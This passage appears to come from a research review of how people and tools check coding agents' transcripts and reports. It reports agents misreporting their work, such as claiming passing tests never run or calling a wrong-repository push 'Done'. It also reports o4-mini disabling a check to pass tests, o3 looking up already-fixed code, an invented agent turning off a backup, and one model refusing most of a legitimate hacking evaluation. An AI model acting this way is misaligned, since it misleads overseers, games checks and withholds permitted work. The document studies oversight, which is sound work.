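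Not everyone took shortcuts all the time. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having too much to review rather than signs of laziness.

Interviews like these can show which routines people follow and why, but not how many errors they miss. People are also bad at remembering where they have looked, so someone who claims to read every line may skip some. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. Most of the 17 gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to skip live monitoring. Developers who delegate longer tasks may watch more closely, or they may have more to skim.

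In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed four software engineers using the coding agent Cline to write a program that finds and copies data in spreadsheets. All four concentrated while planning the task. Once the agent began to write and run code, two looked around the room until it produced results or asked a question. Afterwards, without access to the screen, none could correctly say how many functions the program had, and only two could reliably summarise what the first function did.

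Catalan and colleagues conclude that the engineers mostly took in the "happy path", the steps that led to the right output. This fits reading by script but is weak evidence for it, because the number of functions isn't a step in any routine, the survey didn't cover steps that never happened, and anyone who wasn't looking at the screen would have done just as badly.

### How much of the log reaches the report

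A developer who doesn't read the log depends on the agent's closing message. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much of the log these messages cover, using SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls from real developers' work with coding agents.

Their first measure is the share of an agent's actions that no claim in its report refers to:

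omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

In a transcript, an omission is a step that never happened, so "unreported share" is a clearer name for the share of steps that the agent took but its report leaves out. The invented run has nine tool calls, and the final report mentions three: the edit, the new test and the test run. The unreported share is 1 − 3/9, or 67%. This measure weights all actions equally, so leaving out the disabled backup counts no more than leaving out the file listing. It also counts "tests pass" as covering step 8, although the agent ran the wrong tests.

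In the real sessions, reports left out an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The unreported share was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an incomplete report is only weak evidence that something went wrong.

The second measure, recoverability, is how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model each report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, such as reading a file, writing one or running a command. They scored the list against the log:

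F1 = 2 × matching actions ÷ (actions in the list + actions in the log)

The report on the invented run implies two edits and one command. All three are in the log, so the score is 2 × 3 ÷ (3 + 9), or 0.5. The real sessions averaged 0.20, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as about a fifth of the log.

Much of this shortfall arises because reports are much shorter than logs. A report that perfectly described four actions from a log of 59 would score only 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59), or 0.13. The researchers also treated the last message of each session as the report. When a session contains several requests, that message may cover only the latest one, which would make reports look less complete than they are.

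Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided the second problem in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* by using all of an agent's reports up to a given point. They asked models 4,799 questions about what had happened in 37 coding tasks, including what had failed and what risks remained.

| What the model could read | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
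| The full record of the run | 92.7% |

The agents answered 93.6% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so the information was available to anyone who knew what to ask. In one run, an agent realised that certain users might get a server error after changing their password, but it didn't explain in its reports when this would happen.

Two people examined a sample of the facts that the models couldn't recover from the reports. By their estimates, over half of the gap came from things the reports mentioned without enough detail. For example, one report mentioned a test with a fake version of a database program, but didn't identify the agent's two test scripts or explain what each did. Vague mentions could matter more to human readers than omissions, because a developer who reads "tested the fix" can fill in the usual details from a mental script of how testing goes and not notice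 that the report never gave them.

Neither study tested human readers, though. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich told their model not to add actions that a competent agent would plausibly have taken. A person with a script might add those actions. That person would probably reconstruct more of a routine log than the model did, but would also be more likely to credit the agent with steps it had skipped.

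### When the report follows the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether an agent's report resembles its stated plan more than its actions. They turned each record into a sequence of action types and found the longest common subsequence (LCS) of each pair. The LCS is the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Divergence is the share of the plan that the log doesn't contain in the planned order:

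divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ length of plan

The repair index compares how well the report fits inside the plan with how well it fits inside the log:

repair = LCS(report, plan) ÷ length of report − LCS(report, log) ÷ length of report

Suppose an agent plans to read the date code, run the program to reproduce the fault, write a fix and run the tests. In fact it reads two files, writes the fix and reads the result, without running anything. The plan is read, run, write, run, and the log is read, read, write, read. They share read and write in that order, so divergence is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. The agent could then write either of these reports:

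| Report | Sequence | Fit with plan | Fit with log | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I reproduced the fault, fixed it and ran the tests" | run, write, run | 3/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| "I read the code, fixed it and checked the edit" | read, write, read | 2/3 | 3/3 | −0.33 |

A positive value means the report is closer to the plan, and a negative value means it is closer to what the agent did.

The plan, log and report were all available for 2,327 sessions. The median repair index was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But the index rose as agents diverged further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55). The median report was closer to the log when agents followed their plans exactly, and closer to the plan when they departed from them most. Agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps, but sessions with more divergence were no more likely to need later correction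 by the developer.

Some of this correlation may be built into the measures. Both formulas use the log, so a log that lacks a common type of action, such as running commands, will tend to raise divergence and repair together, whatever the agent had planned. Adjusting for the lengths of the three records hardly changed the result, but it doesn't remove this problem. Comparing each report with a plan from an unrelated session would show how much of the drift is towards the agent's own plan and how much is towards the way bug fixes usually go. The action types are also very coarse. Running the address tests and running the date tests both count as running a command, so the mistake at step 8 wouldn't count as divergence.

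If the drift is real, it could make the first review shortcut more dangerous. Readers in the memory experiments brought their own scripts to the story, whereas a developer who has read an agent's plan has a script for that particular run. The report may then list planned steps as done when they never happened. Checking the report against the plan wouldn't reveal the error, because the two would agree and only the log would differ. Auditors face a similar problem when their working papers already contain last year's entries.

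This link between plans, reports and readers' beliefs is a conjecture. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed only what agents wrote and did, so their results can't show that anyone believed a false report. A plan could even help a reviewer, as people in one experiment noticed that a spreadsheet was missing a sheet because the task description had led them to expect three. Whether it helps probably depends on whether the reviewer compares the plan with the log or reads only the plan.

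### "All tests pass"

In one SWE-chat session, the agent reported "All tests pass," but it had never run a test. The 12 actions in its log only read files or searched the text of the test files. Another agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but its log ended with a command that only displays the state of the files.

A developer could easily believe either claim, because running tests and pushing changes are normal ways to finish a task. The first session's log might not look wrong at a glance, since test file names would appear throughout it.

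Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to count such claims by having a model judge whether the log supported each one. To validate this, they compared the model's verdicts on 99 claims with hand coding of the same claims. The model found 67% of the claims supported, while the hand coding found only 36%. The verdicts agreed on 55.6% of the claims, but with proportions like these, chance alone would produce agreement on 45.5%. Cohen's kappa expresses how far agreement exceeds chance:

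kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.556 − 0.455) ÷ (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

This is only a little above chance, so the model failed the check, and most of its errors favoured the agent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusions from the model's overall finding that 35% of claims were unsupported. The failed check is also a reason not to hand transcripts to a single model and accept its verdict.

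*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate from the same collection of sessions. One researcher compared 435 reports with the preceding records, and another verified the annotations. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). Developers who check reports regularly would therefore encounter errors often, so rarity alone is a poor explanation for why they miss them.

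Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that an agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Most of these (69%) overstated what the agent had achieved, often alongside real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". This substitution looks like success because every expected step appears in the log. Users needed a median of three further messages to sort out a disputed claim.

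These cases again include only errors that users noticed. Researchers could learn more from the 435 sampled reports by checking how often developers objected after the 162 faulty ones. But a developer who didn't object might have missed the error, thought it trivial or fixed it without comment.

Claims of success seem to need more checking than admissions of failure. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built or improved other agents and then reported on their work. Nine final reports contradicted the record, and in all nine the agent claimed the work was complete. None of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion contradicted the record. In one of the nine, the agent vouched for a version of the program it had never run. A reviewer could easily miss this because the log contains successful runs, and people tend to remember steps in their usual order, with testing after the last edit.

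### How evaluators search transcripts

Organisations that test AI models can't read everything either. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models that had each attempted 71 hacking challenges ten times. Most transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages. The researchers first read a sample of failed attempts at ten challenges, looking particularly for software faults and signs that a model could have done better. They then used software to search the collection and another model to scan some of the messages.

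Their most striking finding was that one model refused to work in about 30% of its attempts. These transcripts ran to about 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". This wasn't visible from the pass rate alone, because a refusal and a failed attempt at the task both score zero. So people can notice a gross departure from the routine once they open a transcript, but this doesn't test whether they would notice one wrong command among hundreds.

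UK AISI acknowledges that its reviewers had no fixed protocol for what to record and that the sample couldn't show how common a problem was. The scanning model worked more reliably on single messages than on whole transcripts. A single message is enough to identify a refusal, but finding a skipped step or a distant contradiction requires looking at several messages together.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the transcripts of its evaluations for cheating. On a set of 498 bug-fixing tasks, it found five cases in which OpenAI's o4-mini passed the tests without fixing the bug. In one, the bug made a check in the program fail, and the model disabled the check. Another model, o3, twice looked up a later version of the code that already contained the fix.

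CAISI warns that spot checks may miss behaviour this infrequent. If five of 498 transcripts contain cheating and a reviewer reads 20 at random, there is about a 19% chance that the sample includes at least one of the five. To raise that chance to 90%, the reviewer would have to read about 180 transcripts, and would still have to recognise the cheating.

CAISI (2025) instead had three AI models score every transcript and combined their scores. People then checked the successful cheating the models had flagged. The developers began with deliberately "overzealous" models and reduced the false alarms later. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives similar advice for rare and serious events, such as an agent deleting a database, because people can easily remove false alarms by hand.

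The models were more reliable when they were given the intended solution to each task. One early method used that solution as a baseline and flagged any successful solution that differed from it. CAISI doesn't report how many of these cases people would have found without the models, and it says its tool may have missed some.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a joint guide from UK AISI, CAISI and other evaluators, recommends reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others. It also suggests sampling runs of different lengths, as well as successful runs that took suspiciously few steps. Reading only the start and end of the invented run would miss the disabled backup at step 7. But it would bring the search that found two faulty comparisons close to the claim that there was only one, which could make the contradiction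 easier to catch.

### Do trained readers agree on the errors?

Even people who know that a run failed often disagree about where it went wrong. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three computer science undergraduates marked the errors in 50 failed transcripts with 1,373 steps in total. They had practised on other transcripts, and they had to cite evidence for every error. They were also instructed not to use their own knowledge of the task to fill in unstated steps.

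Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.54, which Qi and colleagues call moderate agreement. All three students agreed on 381 errors. They agreed less (kappa 0.38) about whether an error was later repaired by the agent, persisted or did no harm. Of the 331 errors that weren't the main cause of a failure, the agent later repaired 205 (62%), so a reviewer who sees a mistake and reads on without objecting will often be right.

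Agreement was higher in a second exercise, in which annotators chose the earliest step responsible for a failure. Kappa was 0.91 for customer-service transcripts, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 for coding transcripts, which averaged 120. However, these annotators had details of the failure and suggestions from three AI models. Qi and colleagues also excluded 24 of the original 110 coding transcripts because no two annotators had chosen the same step. Kappa may have been lower for coding because the transcripts were longer, but code is also harder to judge than a conversation about a flight booking.

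Low agreement doesn't show that annotators were blind to errors, because an annotator who left a step unmarked may have overlooked it or considered it acceptable. The individual marks could still provide a rough test of the script account if the steps were sorted by how well they fit the usual routine. The filling-in claim predicts that annotators will most often miss errors inside steps that look routine, such as running the wrong test file, while the passing-over claim predicts that they will most often miss steps that don't belong in the routine.

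## Trials of review displays

A developer checking an agent's work has its plan, its closing message and a long log, but often nothing that connects them. Designers have proposed displays that link the three, summarise the log, flag suspicious steps or make reviewers think before they read. Few trials have tested whether such displays help people find deviations. Some measured speed or confidence instead, which can improve without better detection. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added a list of requirements to their display, reviewers became more confident but missed just as many wrong answers.

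### Matching the plan to the log

One design puts each planned step next to the action that carried it out. It marks steps that have no matching action and actions that have no matching step.

| Planned step | Matching action in the log |
|---|---|
| Find the date comparison | Steps 2 and 3 |
| Reproduce the fault with an invoice dated the 31st | None |
| Correct the comparison | Step 5 |
| Add a test for the 31st | Steps 4 and 6 |
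| Run the date tests | Step 8, if any test run counts |
| None | Step 1 (listed files), step 7 (turned off the backup), step 9 (displayed the edits) |

The skipped reproduction now shows up as a gap in the table. The disabled backup is listed too, but between two harmless steps. Real sessions often have dozens of actions, so the last row could be long enough to hide the backup step again.

If the software compares only types of action, step 8 counts as running the tests, and the reviewer is falsely reassured. The display reveals the wrong test file only if the software also compares file names. "Run the date tests" then has no match, and the display lists step 8 as unplanned. But this stricter rule would also flag an agent that sensibly ran every test in the project. Neither rule would reveal the contradiction about the number of faulty files, because the plan doesn't mention it.

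An agent's own plan is a weak standard to check its transcript against. If the plan never included reproducing the fault, the check wouldn't reveal that the agent had skipped this step. Many gaps between the plan and the transcript would probably be harmless too, since Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that straying from the plan didn't make later correction more likely.

A tool can instead work out a plan from the user's request. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, describe AgentPex, which uses a model to predict the tool calls a task should need and then compares the prediction with the log. In their main example, an airline customer with seven reservations asked an agent to find and cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two, told the customer so, and got a perfect score for the outcome. AgentPex flagged that the agent had never looked the reservations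 up again to confirm the cancellations, a step that a person could easily assume it had taken. Sharma and colleagues tested the tool's verdicts but not whether people review better with its help.

### Linking claims to evidence

In another design, software splits the agent's closing message into claims and shows the log entries that bear on each one, or warns that there are none. In the real session where an agent reported "All tests pass" after only reading and searching files, a simple check for a command that runs tests would have been enough to flag the claim.

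The invented run is harder, because each claim has something behind it.

| Claim in the final report | What the display could show |
|---|---|
| The faulty comparison was in one place | Step 2, which found the same comparison in two files |
| It is now correct | Step 5, which edited one of the files |
| A new test covers the 31st | Step 6, which added the test |
| Tests pass | Step 8, with fourteen passes in `test_billing_address.py` |

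The first row brings together the two halves of the distant contradiction, which would be this design's greatest advantage. This works only if the software searches for evidence against a claim as well as for it. Software that searches only for support might link the claim to step 3, where the agent found the fault in `statements.py`, making the claim look sound. The last row helps only if the reviewer reads the file name, and a plain tick beside "tests pass" would hide the substitution. The skipped reproduction and the disabled backup wouldn't appear, because the report mentions neither.

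Links probably also need to make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations made people rely less on wrong AI answers only when checking took less effort than doing the task themselves. A link to one line of test results would meet that standard, but a link to several screens of output might not. In the closest trial on agents' work, which used the citation display for Magentic-UI, people still misjudged nearly half of the wrong answers.

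Software can also link claims to the wrong evidence, and the model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used to check claims was unreliable. Simple rules, such as looking for any test command, may be more reliable, but they apply to few claims.

### Visual overviews

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that shows AI agents as workers at desks in a cartoon office. Each desk opens several views of the agent's run, including a feed of events, a timeline and a record of its commands.

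Eight people each reviewed one run in AgentGUI and another in the agent's ordinary dashboard. The runs came from two research tasks, one of which was training a program to classify medical images. For each run, participants answered 14 or 15 questions, such as how long the agent had spent on an activity or which files it had produced.

| | Ordinary dashboard | AgentGUI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 145 seconds | 90 seconds |
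| Correct answers | 80% | 93% |

The gain in speed is fairly convincing for such a small trial, since the average time fell for all five types of question. The gain in accuracy is less convincing because one person scored only 50% with the ordinary dashboard. Without that score, the dashboard's average would have been about 84%.

The bigger problem for our purposes is that the questions told people what to look for, and the quiz also guided them on where to find it. A reviewer who has to answer "which test file did the agent run?" will probably get step 8 right with either display. The trial doesn't show whether anyone would have thought to check this without being asked. A timeline could also make some deviations harder to see. Turning off a backup takes a moment, so step 7 would take up very little space, and a skipped step would take up none.

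Wu and colleagues tested a graph of an agent's steps. Their study is somewhat better evidence that a picture can help reviewers detect errors, because the reviewers had to find the errors themselves.

AgentGUI also has an automated manager, which works a little like the claim-to-evidence design. It breaks a task into criteria, gathers evidence for each from the transcript and the agent's files, and sends the agent back to work if something is missing. Zhao and colleagues tested it on small models that had to produce 15 files from a made-up patient's records. A single audit raised the completion rate from 44% to 78% for one model and from 92% to 98% for the largest. But the scoring program checked only whether the files existed, so the trial shows that the manager can get agents to produce missing files but not whether it can detect incorrect ones. Some agents might also have improved on a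 second attempt without the audit.

### Judging before reading the agent's account

A display can also control when reviewers see the agent's account. In medicine, checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a quick judgment and make the doctor reason it through. Psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice.

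The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong for a quarter of the meals. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer by themselves first and then decide whether to change their answer. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

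| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice behind an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

With an obstacle, people were about three times as likely to be right when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse than people with no AI. Their overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the averages, they were right about 67% of the time when the advice was good, compared with 72% for people who saw it immediately. That difference may be due to chance, but a real loss would matter more with an AI that is rarely wrong. The three obstacles didn't differ reliably from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is best. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most.

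A transcript reviewer could apply the same idea by listing what a proper fix requires before opening the agent's report. For the billing fault, the list might include reproducing the fault, looking for other copies of the comparison and running the date tests. This would turn an unspoken script into specific things to look for, and people in the search experiments found specific targets more reliably than broad categories. The list should help most with omissions, but it would do little to reveal the disabled backup, which hardly anyone would think to include. This is a proposal, though, and the meal experiment involved a very different task from reading a log.

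Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, came closer. They had 214 people review AI-generated plans and drafts for writing tasks, such as tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. One plan had a wrong step (a substitution), one lacked an essential step (an omission) and one had irrelevant steps (an addition). Each draft followed its plan, including the errors.

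Before giving a final verdict, some participants had to say what the AI had assumed at one step. Others had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty outputs and the "what if" group accepted the most. The difference between those two groups was reliable, but neither differed reliably from the control group.

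When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the order of the four groups reversed exactly, and the assumptions question came out worst. The effect of the planted errors also reversed: people judged faulty outputs less accurately than sound ones in the raw figures, but more accurately in the adjusted figures. One analysis could have coded right and wrong answers the other way round. Unless someone explains the reversals, the trial is poor evidence for or against either question. It also can't show which kind of deviation people miss most, because each error appeared in a different task.

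Other results are mixed as well. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) points out that most trials of such methods have lasted a single session. A reviewer who writes a thoughtful list for the first transcript might paste the same list into the fiftieth.

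### Automatic flags

AgentPex, the tool that predicts a plan, also extracts rules from an agent's standing instructions and has a model judge from the log whether the agent broke any. For the airline agent, it extracted 68 rules about what the agent writes and 36 about the order of its steps. Sharma and colleagues ran it on 424 transcripts of agents doing customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies. AgentPex found at least one breach of procedure in 48 of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, achieved a perfect outcome.

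Most of these breaches probably mattered little. Across all of that model's runs, the tool counted 449 messages in which the agent both wrote to the customer and called a tool, but only 30 skipped checks and 11 sums that the agent did without the required calculator. Sharma and colleagues warn that developers who are alerted to every minor breach will soon suffer from alert fatigue.

Combining the results into one score doesn't solve this. AgentPex caps a run's overall score at its lowest score on any critical measure. The airline run got 85 out of 100, the same as its score on the rules for what the agent writes. The tool had found four minor slips under those rules, such as overly polite phrasing. Someone who saw only the 85 couldn't tell that the agent had skipped a check.

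The tool's flags seem fairly sound. Human annotators looked at 13 flagged breaches and found no false alarms. But they looked at only two cases that the tool had passed, so we know much less about what it misses.

AgentPex extracts only rules that the instructions state explicitly, so no rule covers step 7 unless the instructions mention backups. The predicted plan might still show step 7 to be an unexpected action.

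Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, lets users choose what to look for. According to Transluce, it turns a vague description such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure that a model can apply to each transcript. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* notes that even people find it hard to agree on what such behaviours are. This approach may work well for omissions, because reviewers wouldn't have to notice that a step was missing. A user could ask of every transcript, "Did the agent make the program fail before it edited the code?" But someone has to think of the question first, and few people would think to ask about backups.

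Users can also give Docent an open request, such as finding the most common ways an agent fails. Transluce's *Docent Agent* says the resulting report cites every run behind each claim, so readers can check it. An open request could reveal problems nobody had specified, but a search for recurring failures may miss something an agent did once. When Transluce released the tool, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Introducing Docent* that it could uncover unexpected behaviours in minutes, but this doesn't tell us what share of deviations it finds.

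A flag's name may also be misleading. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong value in 15% of calls. One of their detectors marked an agent as having verified its work if the agent had repeated a calculation. One of the researchers reviewed a selection of transcripts and agreed with this detector on 67 of 81 (83%).

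The reviewer saw verification in only six of the 81 transcripts, so a detector that always answered "not verified" would have been right 75 times. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.29. The figures imply that the detector reported verification in 16 transcripts and that the reviewer agreed on just four of them. In the other 12, the detector had counted any repeated call as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop. Software can therefore make a similar filling-in error by accepting something that resembles the expected step.

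This labelling isn't easy for people either. Two annotators who labelled 40 other transcripts without seeing the automatic labels agreed with each other no better (kappa 0.29).

The detector also overlooked recoveries. When the calculator returned 29 instead of 30, for example, an agent might carry on with 30 without rerunning the calculation or mentioning the error. The final answer was right, but a reviewer would have had to compare two neighbouring lines to see that the agent had overruled its tool. Checking also varied with the task. Three models often reran a faulty calculation in the arithmetic problems but never in a set of chemistry questions with the same calculator. A reviewer who has seen an agent check its sums on easy tasks could wrongly expect it to do so on harder ones.

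Adeniji and colleagues built a viewer that shows each label with the log entries it is based on and lets reviewers overrule the label. This should make bad labels easier to catch, but the team didn't test whether reviewers caught more of them.

### What a tool leaves unmarked

Automatic flags may also change how people read the rest of a transcript. The best evidence comes from mammography, where software marks areas that might contain a cancer. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reviews experiments in which correct marks helped people find cancers. When the software failed to mark a cancer or marked the wrong place, people missed more cancers than they did without the software.

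An invented example shows why a team might not notice this cost. Suppose reviewers without a tool catch 60% of deviations. With a tool, they catch 90% of those it flags and 40% of those it doesn't. If the tool flags a share *f* of all deviations, the total share caught is:

0.9 × *f* + 0.4 × (1 − *f*)

When the tool flags 80% of deviations (*f* = 0.8), reviewers catch 80% overall, up from 60% without it. But they catch only 40% of the kinds of deviation the tool can't detect, down from 60%. If the tool flags only 40% of deviations, the overall rate falls back to 60%, and the tool gives no overall benefit. In the billing run, a flag on the wrong test file could make a reviewer less likely to notice the disabled backup.

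Over-reliance on detection software doesn't seem to depend on marks drawing the eye. When Patterson and Kunar replaced the marks on the image with a written message beside it, people still relied on the software too much. They missed fewer cancers when a definite message ("Cancer Present") appeared only as an alert than when every image carried a verdict. For transcripts, this suggests flagging suspicious steps and leaving the rest blank, rather than labelling them "no problems found". Another experiment, *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that telling people about the software's drawbacks reduced their over-reliance and kept its benefits.

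The people in Patterson and Kunar's experiments were trained novices, so radiologists might do better. Studies of a different error, in which the software gives wrong advice, suggest that experience helps but doesn't fully protect readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false marks reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but didn't change the share for very experienced readers. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, and even the very experienced ones' accuracy fell from 82% to 46% when the software's suggestion was wrong.

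Showing the marks only after people have searched the image themselves may help. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared this with showing the marks and the image together. People missed fewer cancers overall when they searched first, with no increase in false alarms. When the marks were optional, people used them in only 34% of trials, so a "show flags" button that reviewers can ignore may do little.

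A transcript display could similarly hide its flags until the reviewer has recorded a first verdict. Reviewers might then skim the first time because they expect the flags to catch whatever they miss. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues that found signs of this. People who knew that software would mark the image afterward looked at less of it in their first search than people who had no software.

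## Trials of training, checklists and planted errors

A team can also change how its reviewers work without changing the display. It can give them a checklist, assign each a viewpoint, plant errors in the transcripts, or rotate people between jobs. Researchers have tested checklists on auditors and programmers, and the results have often been disappointing.

### Fraud checklists

Audit firms give their staff lists of "red flags", circumstances that make fraud more likely, such as a board controlled by one family. In 1989, Pincus tested a questionnaire of this kind. *An Examination of the Factors That Influence an Auditor's Decision* (Hayes, 2006) reports that auditors with the questionnaire gathered information more uniformly and completely than those without it, but didn't reach better conclusions. Wood, in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, reports that when the case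 involved fraud, auditors with the questionnaire rated the risk of fraud lower than the others did, and when it didn't, the two groups' ratings were about the same. Pincus suspected that the questionnaire led auditors to weigh good and bad signs evenly, while those without it concentrated on the bad ones.

Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a real fraud case from the files of the US financial regulator. Auditors with a standard risk checklist again rated the risk lower than those without one. Some also received a standard audit program, a list of the usual procedures much like a written script. They designed less effective tests for fraud than auditors without a program, and were no more willing to consult a fraud specialist. But the experiment didn't include a company without fraud for comparison, so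 the checklist may have made auditors less suspicious in general rather than worse at recognizing fraud.

Wood's own experiment included both kinds of company. In it, 140 auditors read about a textbook publisher and rated the likelihood of fraud from 0 to 9. Half of them read a description that included irrelevant facts, such as that the staff had lost one of their 11 holidays.

| Publisher | Facts in the description | Average rating with a checklist | Average rating without one |
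|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk of fraud | Relevant only | 7.00 | 6.07 |
| Higher risk of fraud | Relevant and irrelevant | 6.50 | 6.60 |
| Lower risk of fraud | Relevant only | 5.58 | 5.61 |
| Lower risk of fraud | Relevant and irrelevant | 4.82 | 5.37 |

The irrelevant facts lowered checklist users' ratings by an average of 0.63 points and raised the ratings of those without a checklist by 0.15. Wood attributes this to auditors comparing a company with their picture of a typical fraudulent one, a habit that a list of red flags strengthens. A fact that matches nothing on the list then seems reassuring, even if it is irrelevant to fraud.

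The statistical support for this is weak (p = 0.04 on a one-tailed test), and the ratings can also be interpreted in the checklist's favor. Checklist users rated the two publishers 1.42 points apart when all the facts were relevant and 1.68 apart when some weren't, compared with 0.46 and 1.23 for auditors without the checklist. The differences between the groups could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that the checklist made auditors worse at telling the publishers apart. Hayes also describes a 1997 experiment by Eining and colleagues in which auditors who relied on a decision aid distinguished better between levels of fraud risk. The safest conclusion is that a checklist can lower suspicion, which is dangerous when there is real fraud.

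### Prompts and checklists in code review

For programmers, a one-line prompt has worked as well as a checklist. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, mostly software engineers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two security faults. It wrote users' passwords into an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Some participants received no special instructions. The rest learned that the researchers were interested in security, and some of them also received a checklist of either 22 or seven items. The shorter list contained only items relevant to this code.

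| What reviewers received | Found the logged password | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Security prompt | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Prompt and 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Prompt and 7-item checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The share of reviewers who found the outdated method roughly tripled with the prompt. Braz and colleagues describe the prompted reviewers as eight times more likely to find a fault, but that figure compares odds. Neither checklist reliably improved on the prompt alone, even though the software warned people who left items unanswered. These counts leave out any sound code that reviewers wrongly flagged, so part of the gain from the prompt may come from reviewers being more willing to object.

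The reviewers' explanations suggest why a list might not help. Many who missed the outdated method said they lacked the knowledge to recognize it. One prompted reviewer had assumed that the method "could be configured in another part of the software", and an unprompted one assumed that someone else would assess security separately. Each assumed a safeguard they had never seen, as the filling-in claim predicts. The only unprompted reviewer to find the logged password worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about card numbers in logs. This is only one case, but it suggests that reminders of specific past errors could help.

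In one experiment, 70 developers at an outsourcing company in India reviewed one short code change and two long ones. Some had no aid, some had an 18-item checklist, and some had software that guided them through the same items for each part of the code in turn. The guided checklist helped most with the short change, and the plain checklist helped with one of the long ones. Wurzel Gonçalves, who worked on the study, told the magazine Horizons that guidance didn't make complex reviews more efficient because it "limits the individual approach". All three groups found few of the defects. Most of the developers had little experience of reviewing, so these differences may not hold for experts.

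A 2026 study, *Evaluating the Effects of Automated Test Results, Model Solutions, and Checklists*, found no significant difference in how accurately students judged each other's code across four types of support. The students were very confident in their assessments.

### How a list becomes a script

A checklist is meant to replace vague expectations with definite questions, but a reviewer can still give each question the usual answer, much as they would fill a slot in a script. The table shows how this might happen with the invented billing run and lists questions that would be harder to answer from habit.

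| Item on the list | Likely quick answer | A question that needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent reproduce the fault? | Presumably, since it found the cause | Which line shows the program failing before the edit? |
| Did the agent run the tests? | Yes, at step 8 | Which test file ran, and does it contain the new test? |
| Did the agent correct the fault? | Yes, at step 5 | How many places had the fault, and which did the agent edit? |
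| Did the agent keep to the task? | Yes, it edited two relevant files | Which commands changed anything besides those files? |

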